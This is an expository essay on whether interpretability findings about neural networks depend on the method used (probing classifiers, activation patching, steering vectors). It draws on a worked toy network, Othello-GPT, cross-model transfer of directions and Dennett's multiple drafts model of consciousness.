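# Whether interpretability findings about neural networks depend on the method used to obtain them

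## The methods, and four meanings of "independent of the method"

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network does some task well, but engineers do not specify what the finished network computes. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, studies the network's internal states as well as its inputs and outputs. Its findings are typically claims about what an internal state represents. For example, a finding might be that a language model encodes the sentiment of a sentence halfway through its computation, or that a particular direction in the model's internal states represents refusing a request.

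Researchers can arrive at such a statement in more than one way. They can train a small classifier to predict the property from the network's internal states. They can also overwrite part of a state, or add something to it, and observe the effect on the output. These procedures do not always lead to the same description, so researchers need to say which one they used. When the descriptions differ, it is unclear how much of a finding is due to the network and how much to the procedure. "Independent of the method" can also mean at least four things, and a finding can be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

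### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, if one leaves out a normalisation step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

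$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention module's update and $m_\ell$ the MLP's. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel through which the components exchange information. Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can take it apart again and ask what each component contributed.

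After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits measures how strongly the network favours one over the other. When the difference is zero, the two tokens are equally probable, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

An activation is the vector $h$ of numbers that the network computes at some internal point for a given input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every activation for an input, but it is hard to say what the numbers stand for.

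### Three methods

A probing classifier is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs that have the property and for inputs that lack it, labels them, and fits a classifier while the network itself stays unchanged. The standard choice for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{property present} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

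Here $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier does well on inputs that it did not see in training, the property is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the activation. This does not show that the network uses the property. For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate probing "weak" in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* when they compare how far different methods support causal claims.

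Activation patching changes the network's computation while it runs. The researcher takes the activation of some component from one run, pastes it into another run in place of the value that belongs there, and lets the rest of the computation continue. With $M$ for a measure of the output, commonly a logit difference, the effect is

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{run with } h) - M(\text{run with } h' \text{ in place of } h)$$

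Zhang and colleagues recount a well-known application, the 2022 study of factual recall by Meng and colleagues. Meng and colleagues gave a model a prompt about the Space Needle and added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name until the probability of "Seattle" dropped sharply. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP states in early layers, at the position of the landmark's name, accounted for much of the recovery, and attention in later layers carried the information to the end of the prompt. In ablation, which is closely related to patching, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Zhang and colleagues call interventions of this kind the gold standard for locating a behaviour, and *Mechanistic Interpretability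 for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) uses the same phrase for patching. However, the result can depend on which replacement value the researcher picks.

Steering adds a vector instead of replacing one. During a run the researcher changes the activation to

$$h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

where $\mu_+$ is the mean activation over inputs that show some behaviour, $\mu_-$ is the mean over inputs that do not, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ is a steering vector. For refusal, one subtracts the mean activation on prompts that the model answers from the mean on prompts that it declines. Adding the difference tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply. Other recipes for $v$ exist, and one of them takes the weights $w$ of a probing classifier and uses them as the steering vector directly.

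A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. They typically find one by patching or ablating many connections and keeping those that affect the output. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary often has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has coordinates, and researchers hope that each direction will match one recognisable concept.

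### One property in two coordinates

A very small artificial network is enough to make the three methods come apart. Suppose that its inputs differ in a single property $z$, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and that its only activation has two coordinates, both equal to $z$:

$$h = (z, z)$$

The network stores the property twice. Its output is the first coordinate, which one can think of as a logit difference between "yes" and "no". Nothing downstream uses the second. Real activations can also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step accesses, as Barez and colleagues note.

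The first method is the probing classifier, with $b = 0$. Since both coordinates equal $z$, $w \cdot h = (w_1 + w_2)z$, and any weights with a positive sum classify every input correctly. Examples are (1, 0), (0, 1), (5, −4) and (−1, 2), the last of which puts a negative weight on the only coordinate that the output uses. In practice researchers add a penalty on the squared length of $w$, partly because on data this clean the fit would otherwise keep improving as the weights grew. This penalty favors some of these equally accurate weights over others. Among weights that sum to 1, the squared length is 41 for (5, −4), 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½), which is the minimum. A researcher who interpreted the weights as showing where the network stores $z$ would report that it stores $z$ equally in both coordinates.

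In a run with $z = +1$, the activation is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Patching in the first coordinate from a run with $z = -1$ changes the activation to (−1, 1) and the output to −1, an effect of 2. Patching in the second coordinate instead changes the activation to (1, −1) and leaves the output at 1, an effect of zero. The researcher who uses patching therefore reports that only the first coordinate affects the output.

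For steering, the difference of class means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). Adding it to a run with $z = -1$ gives (1, 1), the same activations as a run with $z = +1$, and changes the output from −1 to 1. Adding (2, 0) or (2, −7) has the same effect on the output.

| Run | Intervention | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = +1$ | none | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $z = +1$ | patch first coordinate from a $z = -1$ run | (−1, 1) | −1 |
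| $z = +1$ | patch second coordinate from a $z = -1$ run | (1, −1) | 1 |
| $z = -1$ | none | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| $z = -1$ | add (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $z = -1$ | add (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| $z = -1$ | add (2, −7) | (1, −8) | 1 |
| $z = -1$ | add (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The three methods test different things about where $z$ is, so their results don't conflict. The classifier seems to place $z$ in both coordinates equally because an outside observer could recover it from either coordinate or from both together. Patching seems to place it in the first alone because the output depends only on that coordinate. Steering seems to place it along any of an unlimited number of directions because adding any vector whose first entry is 2 gives a $z = -1$ run the output of a $z = +1$ run. All three results are correct, as one can check from the definition of the network.

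People make mistakes when they apply the answer to one of these questions to another. The weights (0, 1) classify perfectly but have no effect as a steering vector at any strength. The weights (−1, 2) also classify perfectly, but adding them to a $z = -1$ run gives (−2, 1) and an output of −2, which is further from the target than before.

### Stability

A finding is stable if the same method produces it again under other defensible settings. Barez and colleagues make stability one of five dimensions for evaluating interpretability work. They would vary settings that should not matter, such as the random seed, small details of the training configuration, and the wording of the prompts. To measure agreement across seeds, they propose running the method several times and averaging the similarity between every pair of results. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different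 seeds often share fewer than half of their dictionary directions, although the common and semantically clear ones tend to recur.

Suppose the researcher ablates a coordinate in the two-coordinate network instead of patching it, setting it to zero or to its average over all inputs, which is also zero. The second coordinate still has no effect. The first still has an effect, but its size is now 1 instead of 2. The finding that the output depends only on the first coordinate is therefore stable under this change of setting, but the finding that the effect is 2 is not.

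Some changes also leave the classifier's weights equal. A squared-length penalty gives equal weights whatever its strength. But another standard penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is exactly 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Which of these the researcher gets then depends on details of the fitting software unrelated to the network.

### Convergence

Convergence means that different methods give the same finding about the same property. In the example, an observer can decode $z$ from the second coordinate, and the output does not depend on the second coordinate. These findings concern different properties, so they are not a failure of convergence. Convergence fails if someone offers the classifier's weights and the patching result as answers to the same question, such as which coordinate the network relies on. The classifier's answer would be stable across seeds, samples and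 penalty strengths but would still conflict with the patching result, so repeating one method many times does not reveal this kind of error.

Steering one coordinate at a time converges with patching, since (2, 0) flips the output and (0, 2) leaves it unchanged. The difference of means, (2, 2), also points in the same direction as the smallest-norm classifier weights, (½, ½), but this agreement deserves less trust. Both vectors come from the same unmodified runs, in which the two coordinates are always equal, so the two methods had to agree. Neither calculation uses the output, so their agreement does not confirm that the network represents $z$ along the diagonal.

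### Uniqueness

A finding is unique, or what statisticians call identifiable, if only one explanation meets the stated criteria. For sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues assume that the activations are sparse sums of directions from some true dictionary. The method is identifiable if training recovers that dictionary, apart from harmless differences in the order and scale of the directions. When the directions overlap too much, more than one sparse combination can produce the same activation, and training is no longer guaranteed to recover the dictionary.

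Uniqueness always depends on the criteria. If the only criterion is that the output of a $z = -1$ run should become 1, then the vector (2, $c$) qualifies for every number $c$. If the vector must also be the shortest one that does this, only (2, 0) qualifies. The classifier also became unique through a preference for short vectors, but its weights lie along (1, 1), so the same tie-breaker, applied to two methods on one network, gives two directions 45 degrees apart. In each case the researcher gets a unique answer by adding a criterion, and needs a further argument to show that the criterion has anything to do with how the network works.

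The same caution applies to real models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, a single direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from declining requests. Barez and colleagues write that its success as a steering vector does not imply that it is the only structure that governs refusal, or the complete one. Other structures that nobody has looked for may have the same influence.

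### Determinacy

The fourth meaning concerns the network more than the method. A finding is determinate if there is a fact that makes it true or false, whether or not any method can discover that fact. For example, the finding that the output does not depend on the second coordinate is determinate, because it would be true even if nobody had invented patching.

Determinacy does not imply uniqueness. Suppose a researcher can only observe ordinary runs and cannot intervene. The rule could be that the output is the first coordinate, the second, or the average of the two, and all three rules fit everything the researcher will ever see. One of them is correct, but more data of the same kind will never show which. A better experiment can, and in this case a single patch is enough.

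Some questions about the network may not be like this. Patching the second coordinate of a $z = +1$ run produces the activation (1, −1), which never occurs naturally, and classifiers that agreed on all natural inputs disagree about which value of $z$ it represents. The weights (1, 0) give +1, the weights (0, 1) give −1, and (½, ½) gives a probability of exactly one half. The output is 1, as in any $z = +1$ run. Steering by (2, −7) can produce the activation (1, −8), for which the output is again 1, but the equal-weights classifier assigns $z = -1$ a probability of about 97 per cent. More measurements would not settle the matter, because a person could know both coordinates and the rule that produces the output and still not know which value of $z$ the activation represents.

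Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth, and there are three positions on this. A realist holds that what a network represents is a fact about the network, which a method can measure well or badly. A Dennettian, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that some of these facts do not exist apart from the probes. A probe in Dennett's sense is any question, signal or intervention that draws a report or response from a subject at a particular moment, and has nothing to do with probing classifiers. A pragmatist holds that an explanation is right or wrong only for a purpose. For example, someone who wants to predict the output may count (1, −1) as +1, while someone who relies on a classifier to monitor the activations may count it as a corrupted reading.

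## The view that representations are facts which methods measure well or badly

Realists hold that a network's representations are facts about the network. To defend this view, they need a definition of representation that does not mention the methods used to detect representations, and a reason to think that those methods detect what the definition describes.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines representations as internal entities, such as symbols or patterns of activity, that stand for other things. A pattern in a neural network might represent Paris. He links the search for representations to a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974 about an imaginary man called Karl: given all the physical facts about Karl, solve for his beliefs, desires and the meanings of his words. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but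 in a language model researchers can fully read the state that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, so only its content, or what it represents, is in question. Lewis's wording suits the realist because it implies that the physical facts settle the content and an interpreter works it out, although it does not guarantee that the problem has only one solution.

Chalmers also gives the example of an interpreter who finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active but does not yet know whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". For a realist, these are different states of the system, and a method that cannot distinguish them is too coarse.

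### What a state must do to represent something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

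Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Similarly, the second coordinate of the two-coordinate network carries all the information about $z$ but does not represent it, because nothing uses that information.

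The misrepresentation criterion is there because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose that BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent the word. Harding would test the explanation by shifting the activation towards "noun" while leaving other information unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

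Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not accept this criterion. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation because a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do fine on the highways, while a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. He also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas a map should help to explain navigation from any point in the city to any other. Yetman and Harding disagree about what representation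 is, but neither's list of conditions mentions a particular method, such as a classifier, a patch or a steering vector.

For information, the separation between the fact and the measurement can be made precise. The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the property, meaning the average uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. Both depend only on the network and the range of inputs. A probing classifier comes in as a way to estimate them. Its expected loss $L$, a standard penalty for confident wrong predictions, cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so

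$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

A yes-or-no property that holds half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If a classifier predicts the property from a network's activations with a loss of 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about it. A better classifier with a loss of 0.1 bits raises that lower limit to 0.9. The two results are consistent because both are lower limits on the same quantity. A classifier that fails completely gives a lower limit of zero, which holds whether or not the information is present. Yetman therefore treats a classifier's success as good evidence that information is present and its failure as poor evidence that it is absent.

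Use is harder to establish. Harding proposes reducing the information that an activation carries about a property, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If the change brings both to 50 per cent, the model was probably using the subject's number. If the change instead gives "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, the output has changed but still distinguishes singular from plural.

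The word "reduce" is difficult to apply because a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore requires the information to drop for every successful probing classifier that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. She suggests that these classifiers should be linear and no larger than necessary, but leaves the full list open. The test therefore depends on a choice of method, although the definition doesn't mention one. A realist can answer that the classifiers stand in for the network's own way of decoding, and that the list improves as it gets closer to that. This seems right if the network has one way of decoding the property. Harding doubts that any single classifier will capture how the network decodes it, because the later layers handle many properties at once and never produce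 an explicit output for any of them.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the method a larger role in determining what counts as a representation. They propose four criteria for when an internal state of a language model counts as something like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires it to be consistent across logically related statements and paraphrases. Uniformity requires one decoding scheme to work across subjects, and use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. They describe uniformity as pragmatic. A representation of truth scattered over many layers would fail it today, when researchers mostly have simple linear classifiers, but might pass once someone has a theory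 of where to look. They add that a state that plays the role of belief would not count if nobody could interpret or measure it.

A realist has to reject that last point, because on the realist view such a state would be a belief representation that current tools cannot read. Uniformity would then describe how convenient the state is to study. So the definitions of information, use and misrepresentation don't involve measuring methods, but uniformity and Harding's procedure for testing use do.

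### Agreement between methods with unrelated faults

Since a definition alone does not show that any method measures the thing defined, realists usually use an argument from robustness, which the philosopher William Wimsatt developed in the early 1980s. If several methods with unrelated faults detect the same thing, their agreement would be a strange coincidence unless the thing were there.

The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he compared more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a fixed amount of a substance. Some estimates came from the way tiny grains settle at different heights in a liquid, others from the random jitter of such grains, the blue of the sky, or radioactive decay. They ranged from about 6 to 7.5 × 10²³, which is loose agreement by modern standards,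 but if there were no molecules, they could have differed by factors of thousands. A mistake about the density of the grains would also not have affected the estimate from the colour of the sky.

The argument applies to neural networks only where the methods' faults are unrelated. The difference of means and the classifier weights in the two-coordinate network don't meet this condition, because both came from the same unmodified runs. A classifier and an intervention are a better pair, because a classifier's usual fault is to pick up something that the network ignores, and intervening on that should have no effect.

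Interpretability results are also harder to compare than Perrin's. His methods all gave a number of molecules, so anyone could see whether they agreed. A classifier gives an accuracy and patching gives a change in a logit, so researchers have to decide what would count as the same result. This is easier if one method's finding yields a definite prediction about the other's. A board game is a good place to look for such predictions because its rules determine which outputs are correct.

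### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Yetman reports that at its best, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When Li and colleagues retrained it on games with a quarter of the game tree missing and tested it on ordinary games, the rate was 99.98 per cent, which a memorised list of games would not explain.

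One possible explanation is that the network keeps track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probing classifiers to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nonlinear classifiers, which were themselves small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Linear classifiers got roughly a fifth of the squares wrong, so the network seemed to store the board in a form that only a nonlinear classifier could read.

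Later in 2023 Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs that belong to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, linear classifiers decoded the board almost perfectly.

A little algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then "mine" is

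$$m = c\,t$$

which is +1 for the mover's own discs and −1 for the opponent's. Suppose that the network stores $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another. To recover the colour one needs $c = m\,t$, a product. A linear classifier can add multiples of $m$ and $t$ together but cannot multiply them. Black discs have $(m, t)$ equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and no straight line separates these two pairs of points. A nonlinear classifier can compute the product, and so it succeeds with either set of labels.

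The results of interventions were consistent with those of the classifiers. Li and colleagues edited the activations until their nonlinear classifiers output a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues got the same kind of shift by adding to the activations a multiple of the direction a linear classifier had found.

Nanda and colleagues' finding depended on their choice of labels to the extent that the board is linearly decodable under one labelling and not under the other. But the labels did not put anything into the network. The direction for $m$ was already there when Li and colleagues trained their linear classifiers, which missed it because they were trained to predict $c$. There is also a reason to use the new labels that is separate from the classifier's success. If one swaps the colours of all the discs and also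 swaps whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that predicts legal moves needs information about which discs belong to the mover, but does not also need their colours. Without a separate reason like this, it would be a serious worry that people who are free to invent new labels will eventually find some that work.

Whether the network represents $m$ *rather than* $c$ is less clear. By the information criterion it represents both, since both are decodable. The use criterion favours $m$, because adding a vector along the direction for $m$ changes the moves as the rules predict. The classifier and the intervention are not as independent as Perrin's methods, because the intervention used a direction found by the classifier. Their agreement is still substantial evidence, because if the classifier had found a pattern irrelevant to the network, adding the vector would have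 done nothing or led to illegal moves.

### Carrying a direction into another network

Othello-GPT is a single small network with a well-defined subject. If representations are facts about how networks handle the world, a realist might also expect a finding in one large model to help with another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models form 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target.

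For each pair they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They then took a direction found with labelled examples in the source, carried it through the map, and applied it in the target. One was a correctness direction, the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option whose activation lay furthest along it. Another was a sentiment direction from 100 film reviews. For correctness they measured recovery,

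$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the target's accuracy without any direction, $E_{\text{native}}$ its accuracy with a direction built from its own labelled activations, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ its accuracy with the imported one. A recovery of 100 per cent means that the imported direction does as well as the home-made one. A negative figure means that it does worse than no direction at all. For sentiment they gave plain accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent and the targets' own directions averaged 89.5.

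| What was carried, and the prompts behind the map | Recovery on ARC (science questions) | Recovery on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real direction, ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Real direction, ordinary questions plus unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Real direction, school arithmetic problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, ordinary questions | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
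| Random direction in the target, no map | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The random directions used as controls scored at about chance on sentiment and did not help on the questions, so the map between models did not make just any direction look useful. Armstrong and colleagues found the same overall pattern for a direction that governs refusal.

The recovery depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map, which are a setting of the method. For ARC it ranged from worse than nothing to 88 per cent. To explain this, Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the activations of two models are linearly related over the prompts used to fit the map, up to random noise, then the carried direction can go wrong only in the part that those prompts don't cover. They use this result to define a coverage score between 0 and 1 that needs no labels from the target. Across maps, pairs and repeated runs, the score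 had a rank correlation with success of 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. The explanation is more convincing because recovery on ARC was only 16 per cent with the ordinary prompts, even though they included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained questions alone, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer.

This is good evidence that separately trained models arrange some information in corresponding ways, but weaker evidence about what the directions represent. Armstrong and colleagues built the source's direction and the target's own direction with the same method, from the same kinds of labelled examples. If that method picks up something that merely accompanies correct answers, such as a confident tone, both directions could reflect it, the map would carry it across, and recovery would still be high. The result therefore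 shows stability across networks more than convergence between methods. Armstrong and colleagues also never steered a model with the correctness and sentiment directions, so those results don't show whether the models use these directions. They cite a 2026 paper by Usama and Chang, who found that information common to several models can have little causal influence on the models' predictions.

### The realist's burden

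If methods measure representations well or badly, then when two results conflict, a realist should be able to say which measurement is bad and what went wrong. Disagreement with a favoured result is not enough to show that a method is faulty. The explanation of the error should also predict where else the method will fail and where it will work.

The coverage account does this. Earlier work had reported that maps between models break down from one subject to another, which might suggest that the models have little in common. Armstrong and colleagues reproduced the breakdown. Maps fitted on one subject explained 48 per cent of the variation in the target model's activations on new prompts from that subject, but on eight other subjects they did much worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects explained 47 per cent. The earlier maps had been applied to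 subjects they were not fitted on, and the failures went away once the fitting data covered those subjects.

The account of Othello-GPT also predicts that linear classifiers will succeed even with the labels "black" and "white" if one trains and tests them only on positions where Black is about to move. In those positions, $t$ is always 1 and $c$ equals $m$.

Findings about truth are harder for the realist. Herrmann and Levinstein describe classifiers that other researchers had trained to tell whether a model takes a statement to be true. The classifiers were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The original data contained no negations, so the classifiers could have learned any of several properties that coincide with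 truth in sentences without "not". On this reading, the classifiers made an error with a known cause.

However, Herrmann and Levinstein also report work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separates true statements from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses is that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement but have no single feature for truth. In that case, a classifier trained on positive statements may have measured the feature for those statements correctly, and the mistake was to assume that there was only one such feature. A realist can accept either explanation, since both are claims about the model, but needs an experiment to choose between them. For example, one could shift activations along the direction for positive statements and see whether the model's judgements of negative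 statements also change.

Some disagreements may also involve no error on either side. Harding allows that if no intervention can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. Two researchers could then give the same pattern different names, and a better instrument would not show that either was wrong. A realist can concede a few cases like this, just as someone can believe in mountains and admit that some have no exact edge. But if such cases were common, there would be far fewer facts for the methods to measure.

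## Dennett's view that some facts do not exist apart from the probes

Daniel Dennett argued that some questions about the human mind have no answer independent of how the mind is probed. These include questions most people would expect to have an answer, such as whether someone was briefly conscious of a flash of light or never conscious of it. He developed the argument with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. *Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) presented it to psychologists and neuroscientists, and Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) treated it at greater length. The best-known formulation is the last sentence of the book's fifth chapter, on page 138: "there are no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness independent of particular probes."

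Dennett's claim is only about the stream of consciousness, meaning the things a person experiences, in the order they experience them. It does not extend to the underlying brain events, so it does not imply that nothing is true about a mind until somebody asks. Dennett also thought that some questions about belief have no answer, but for reasons unrelated to probes, and one could accept either claim and reject the other.

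### The theatre and the drafts

Dennett argues against a picture of the mind he calls the Cartesian Theater, in which everything comes together at one place in the brain and becomes conscious there, as if on a stage in front of an audience. Descartes thought the audience was an immaterial mind. Few scientists now believe in such a mind, but Dennett thinks many of them still assume there is a stage. If there were one, a sight or sound would become conscious when it arrived there, and the order of arrival would be the order of experience. Every question about what a person was conscious of, and when, would then have an answer, even if nobody could find it.

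In Dennett's alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, a visual stimulus sets off trains of events in the cortex. Different areas detect that something has appeared, then where it is, its shape, its colour, its motion and finally what it is. None of these results has to wait for the others or travel to a central place. As soon as an area has made a discrimination, the result can affect a button press, a memory, or what the person is ready to see next. Some results fade without a trace, while others last long enough for the person to report them.

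A probe elicits a narrative from whatever is available at that moment, and a probe at another moment may elicit a different one. An experimenter who waits too long may find no narrative left, but one who asks very early disturbs the process. Dennett sees no ideal moment in between, because perception turns into memory gradually. He compares the situation to an academic article that circulates in several versions while the author keeps revising it. If most of the readers who matter read an early draft, calling any one version the published text is somewhat arbitrary.

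Dennett claims that before the probe there was no fact about which contents were conscious. This is stronger than the claim that probes disturb the process, which a realist could accept, since a thermometer can change the temperature of a small cup of water even though the water had a temperature beforehand. One of Dennett's examples is a person who notices a clock striking only after four or five chimes, but can count back to the first. A realist might say that the brain stored the early chimes unconsciously and that they became conscious when the person paid attention. Someone else might say that the person heard them consciously all along and had almost forgotten them. Dennett thinks there is no fact for these two people to disagree about.

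Dennett is not entirely consistent on this. He says that drivers who cannot remember the last few miles of road are better thought of as conscious with rapid memory loss than as unconscious, since they could have reported a few details if asked. That is one of the two verdicts he refuses to choose between elsewhere. Perhaps the difference is that a drive lasts many minutes, whereas his main argument concerns fractions of a second.

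### Colour phi

The main argument uses an illusion called colour phi, which the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied in the 1970s. A red spot flashes on a screen, and very soon afterwards a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and turns from red to green on the way. This is puzzling because they seem to see green before the green spot flashes, but the brain has no information about that colour until then.

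Made-up timings help separate the two explanations. Suppose the brain registers the red spot at 100 milliseconds and the green one at 300, and at 350 mistakenly concludes that one spot moved and changed colour. A second later, the person describes what happened.

On the Orwellian reading, named for the rewriting of history in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person was conscious of a still red spot at about 150 milliseconds and of a still green spot shortly after 300. At 350 the brain replaced that memory with a false one. On the Stalinesque reading, named after Stalin's show trials, nothing became conscious until perhaps 400 milliseconds. By then the brain had edited the material, so the person actually experienced a moving spot that changed colour.

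Dennett goes through the evidence that might decide between these readings and finds that each can explain all of it.

| Evidence | Orwellian explanation | Stalinesque explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The person reports a moving spot | The report is a sincere mistake about what the person experienced | The report is an accurate description of a mistaken experience |
| The person presses a button in response to the red spot | The person responded to something conscious and then forgot it | The person responded to something that was never conscious |
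| It feels to the person as if the spot moved | A false memory feels this way | A false experience feels this way |
| A scanner times every brain event | The conclusion at 350 ms came after consciousness of the red spot | The conclusion at 350 ms came before consciousness of the red spot |

Dennett imagines scientists who know exactly when and where every representation arises in the nervous system. They could put limits on when the person became conscious of the red spot, because this cannot have happened before the brain registered the spot or too late to influence the person's report. But these limits may be several hundred milliseconds apart, and both readings fit within that interval. The two theorists can agree on every brain event and disagree only about which ones come before experience. Dennett concludes that the difference between them is merely verbal.

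Even a subject who pays very close attention cannot settle the disagreement between the two theorists, because it concerns short gaps between the flashes, where the subject cannot tell the illusion from real motion. If the experimenter lengthens the gap, people do begin to notice that they are inferring the motion and not seeing it, but both theorists expect this.

The same deadlock arises in metacontrast. An experimenter flashes a coloured disc for about 30 milliseconds and immediately follows it with a ring that fits closely around where the disc was. People say they saw only the ring, but when made to guess whether there were one or two stimuli, they do much better than chance. The usual, Stalinesque explanation is that the ring kept the disc out of consciousness, and the disc influenced the guesses unconsciously. An Orwellian would say that people saw the disc, which is why they guess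 well, and that the ring then wiped out almost all memory of it.

### What Dennett grants

Dennett and Kinsbourne state in the summary of their article that the brain events picking out the colours and positions of the spots have definite times. They deny that these times fix the order of experience, or that any one series of the events is the single, official stream of consciousness. They allow for complete knowledge of the brain events, so their argument does not depend on poor instruments. One can therefore ask whether it also applies to a network whose every activation is readable.

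The distinction between vehicle and content explains how brain events can occur in one order and be experienced in another. Someone who reads "Bill came to the party after Sally, but Jane was there before either of them" learns about Jane last but understands that she came first. In colour phi, the brain picks out red, then green, then a change from red to green. The subject reports red, then the change, then green. The brain events (the vehicles) occur in the first order but represent the second (the content), so nothing has to travel back in time.

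The model also makes predictions that evidence can count against. Dennett originally held that the brain does not create the missing stages of the spot's journey, since it can just conclude that the spot moved. The psychologist Roger Shepard and others replied that in some illusions the brain does pass through something like the intermediate stages. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentaries on the original article, accept this and admit that they had given an overstated impression. They add that a brain state can signal motion without being a film of motion for someone inside to watch.

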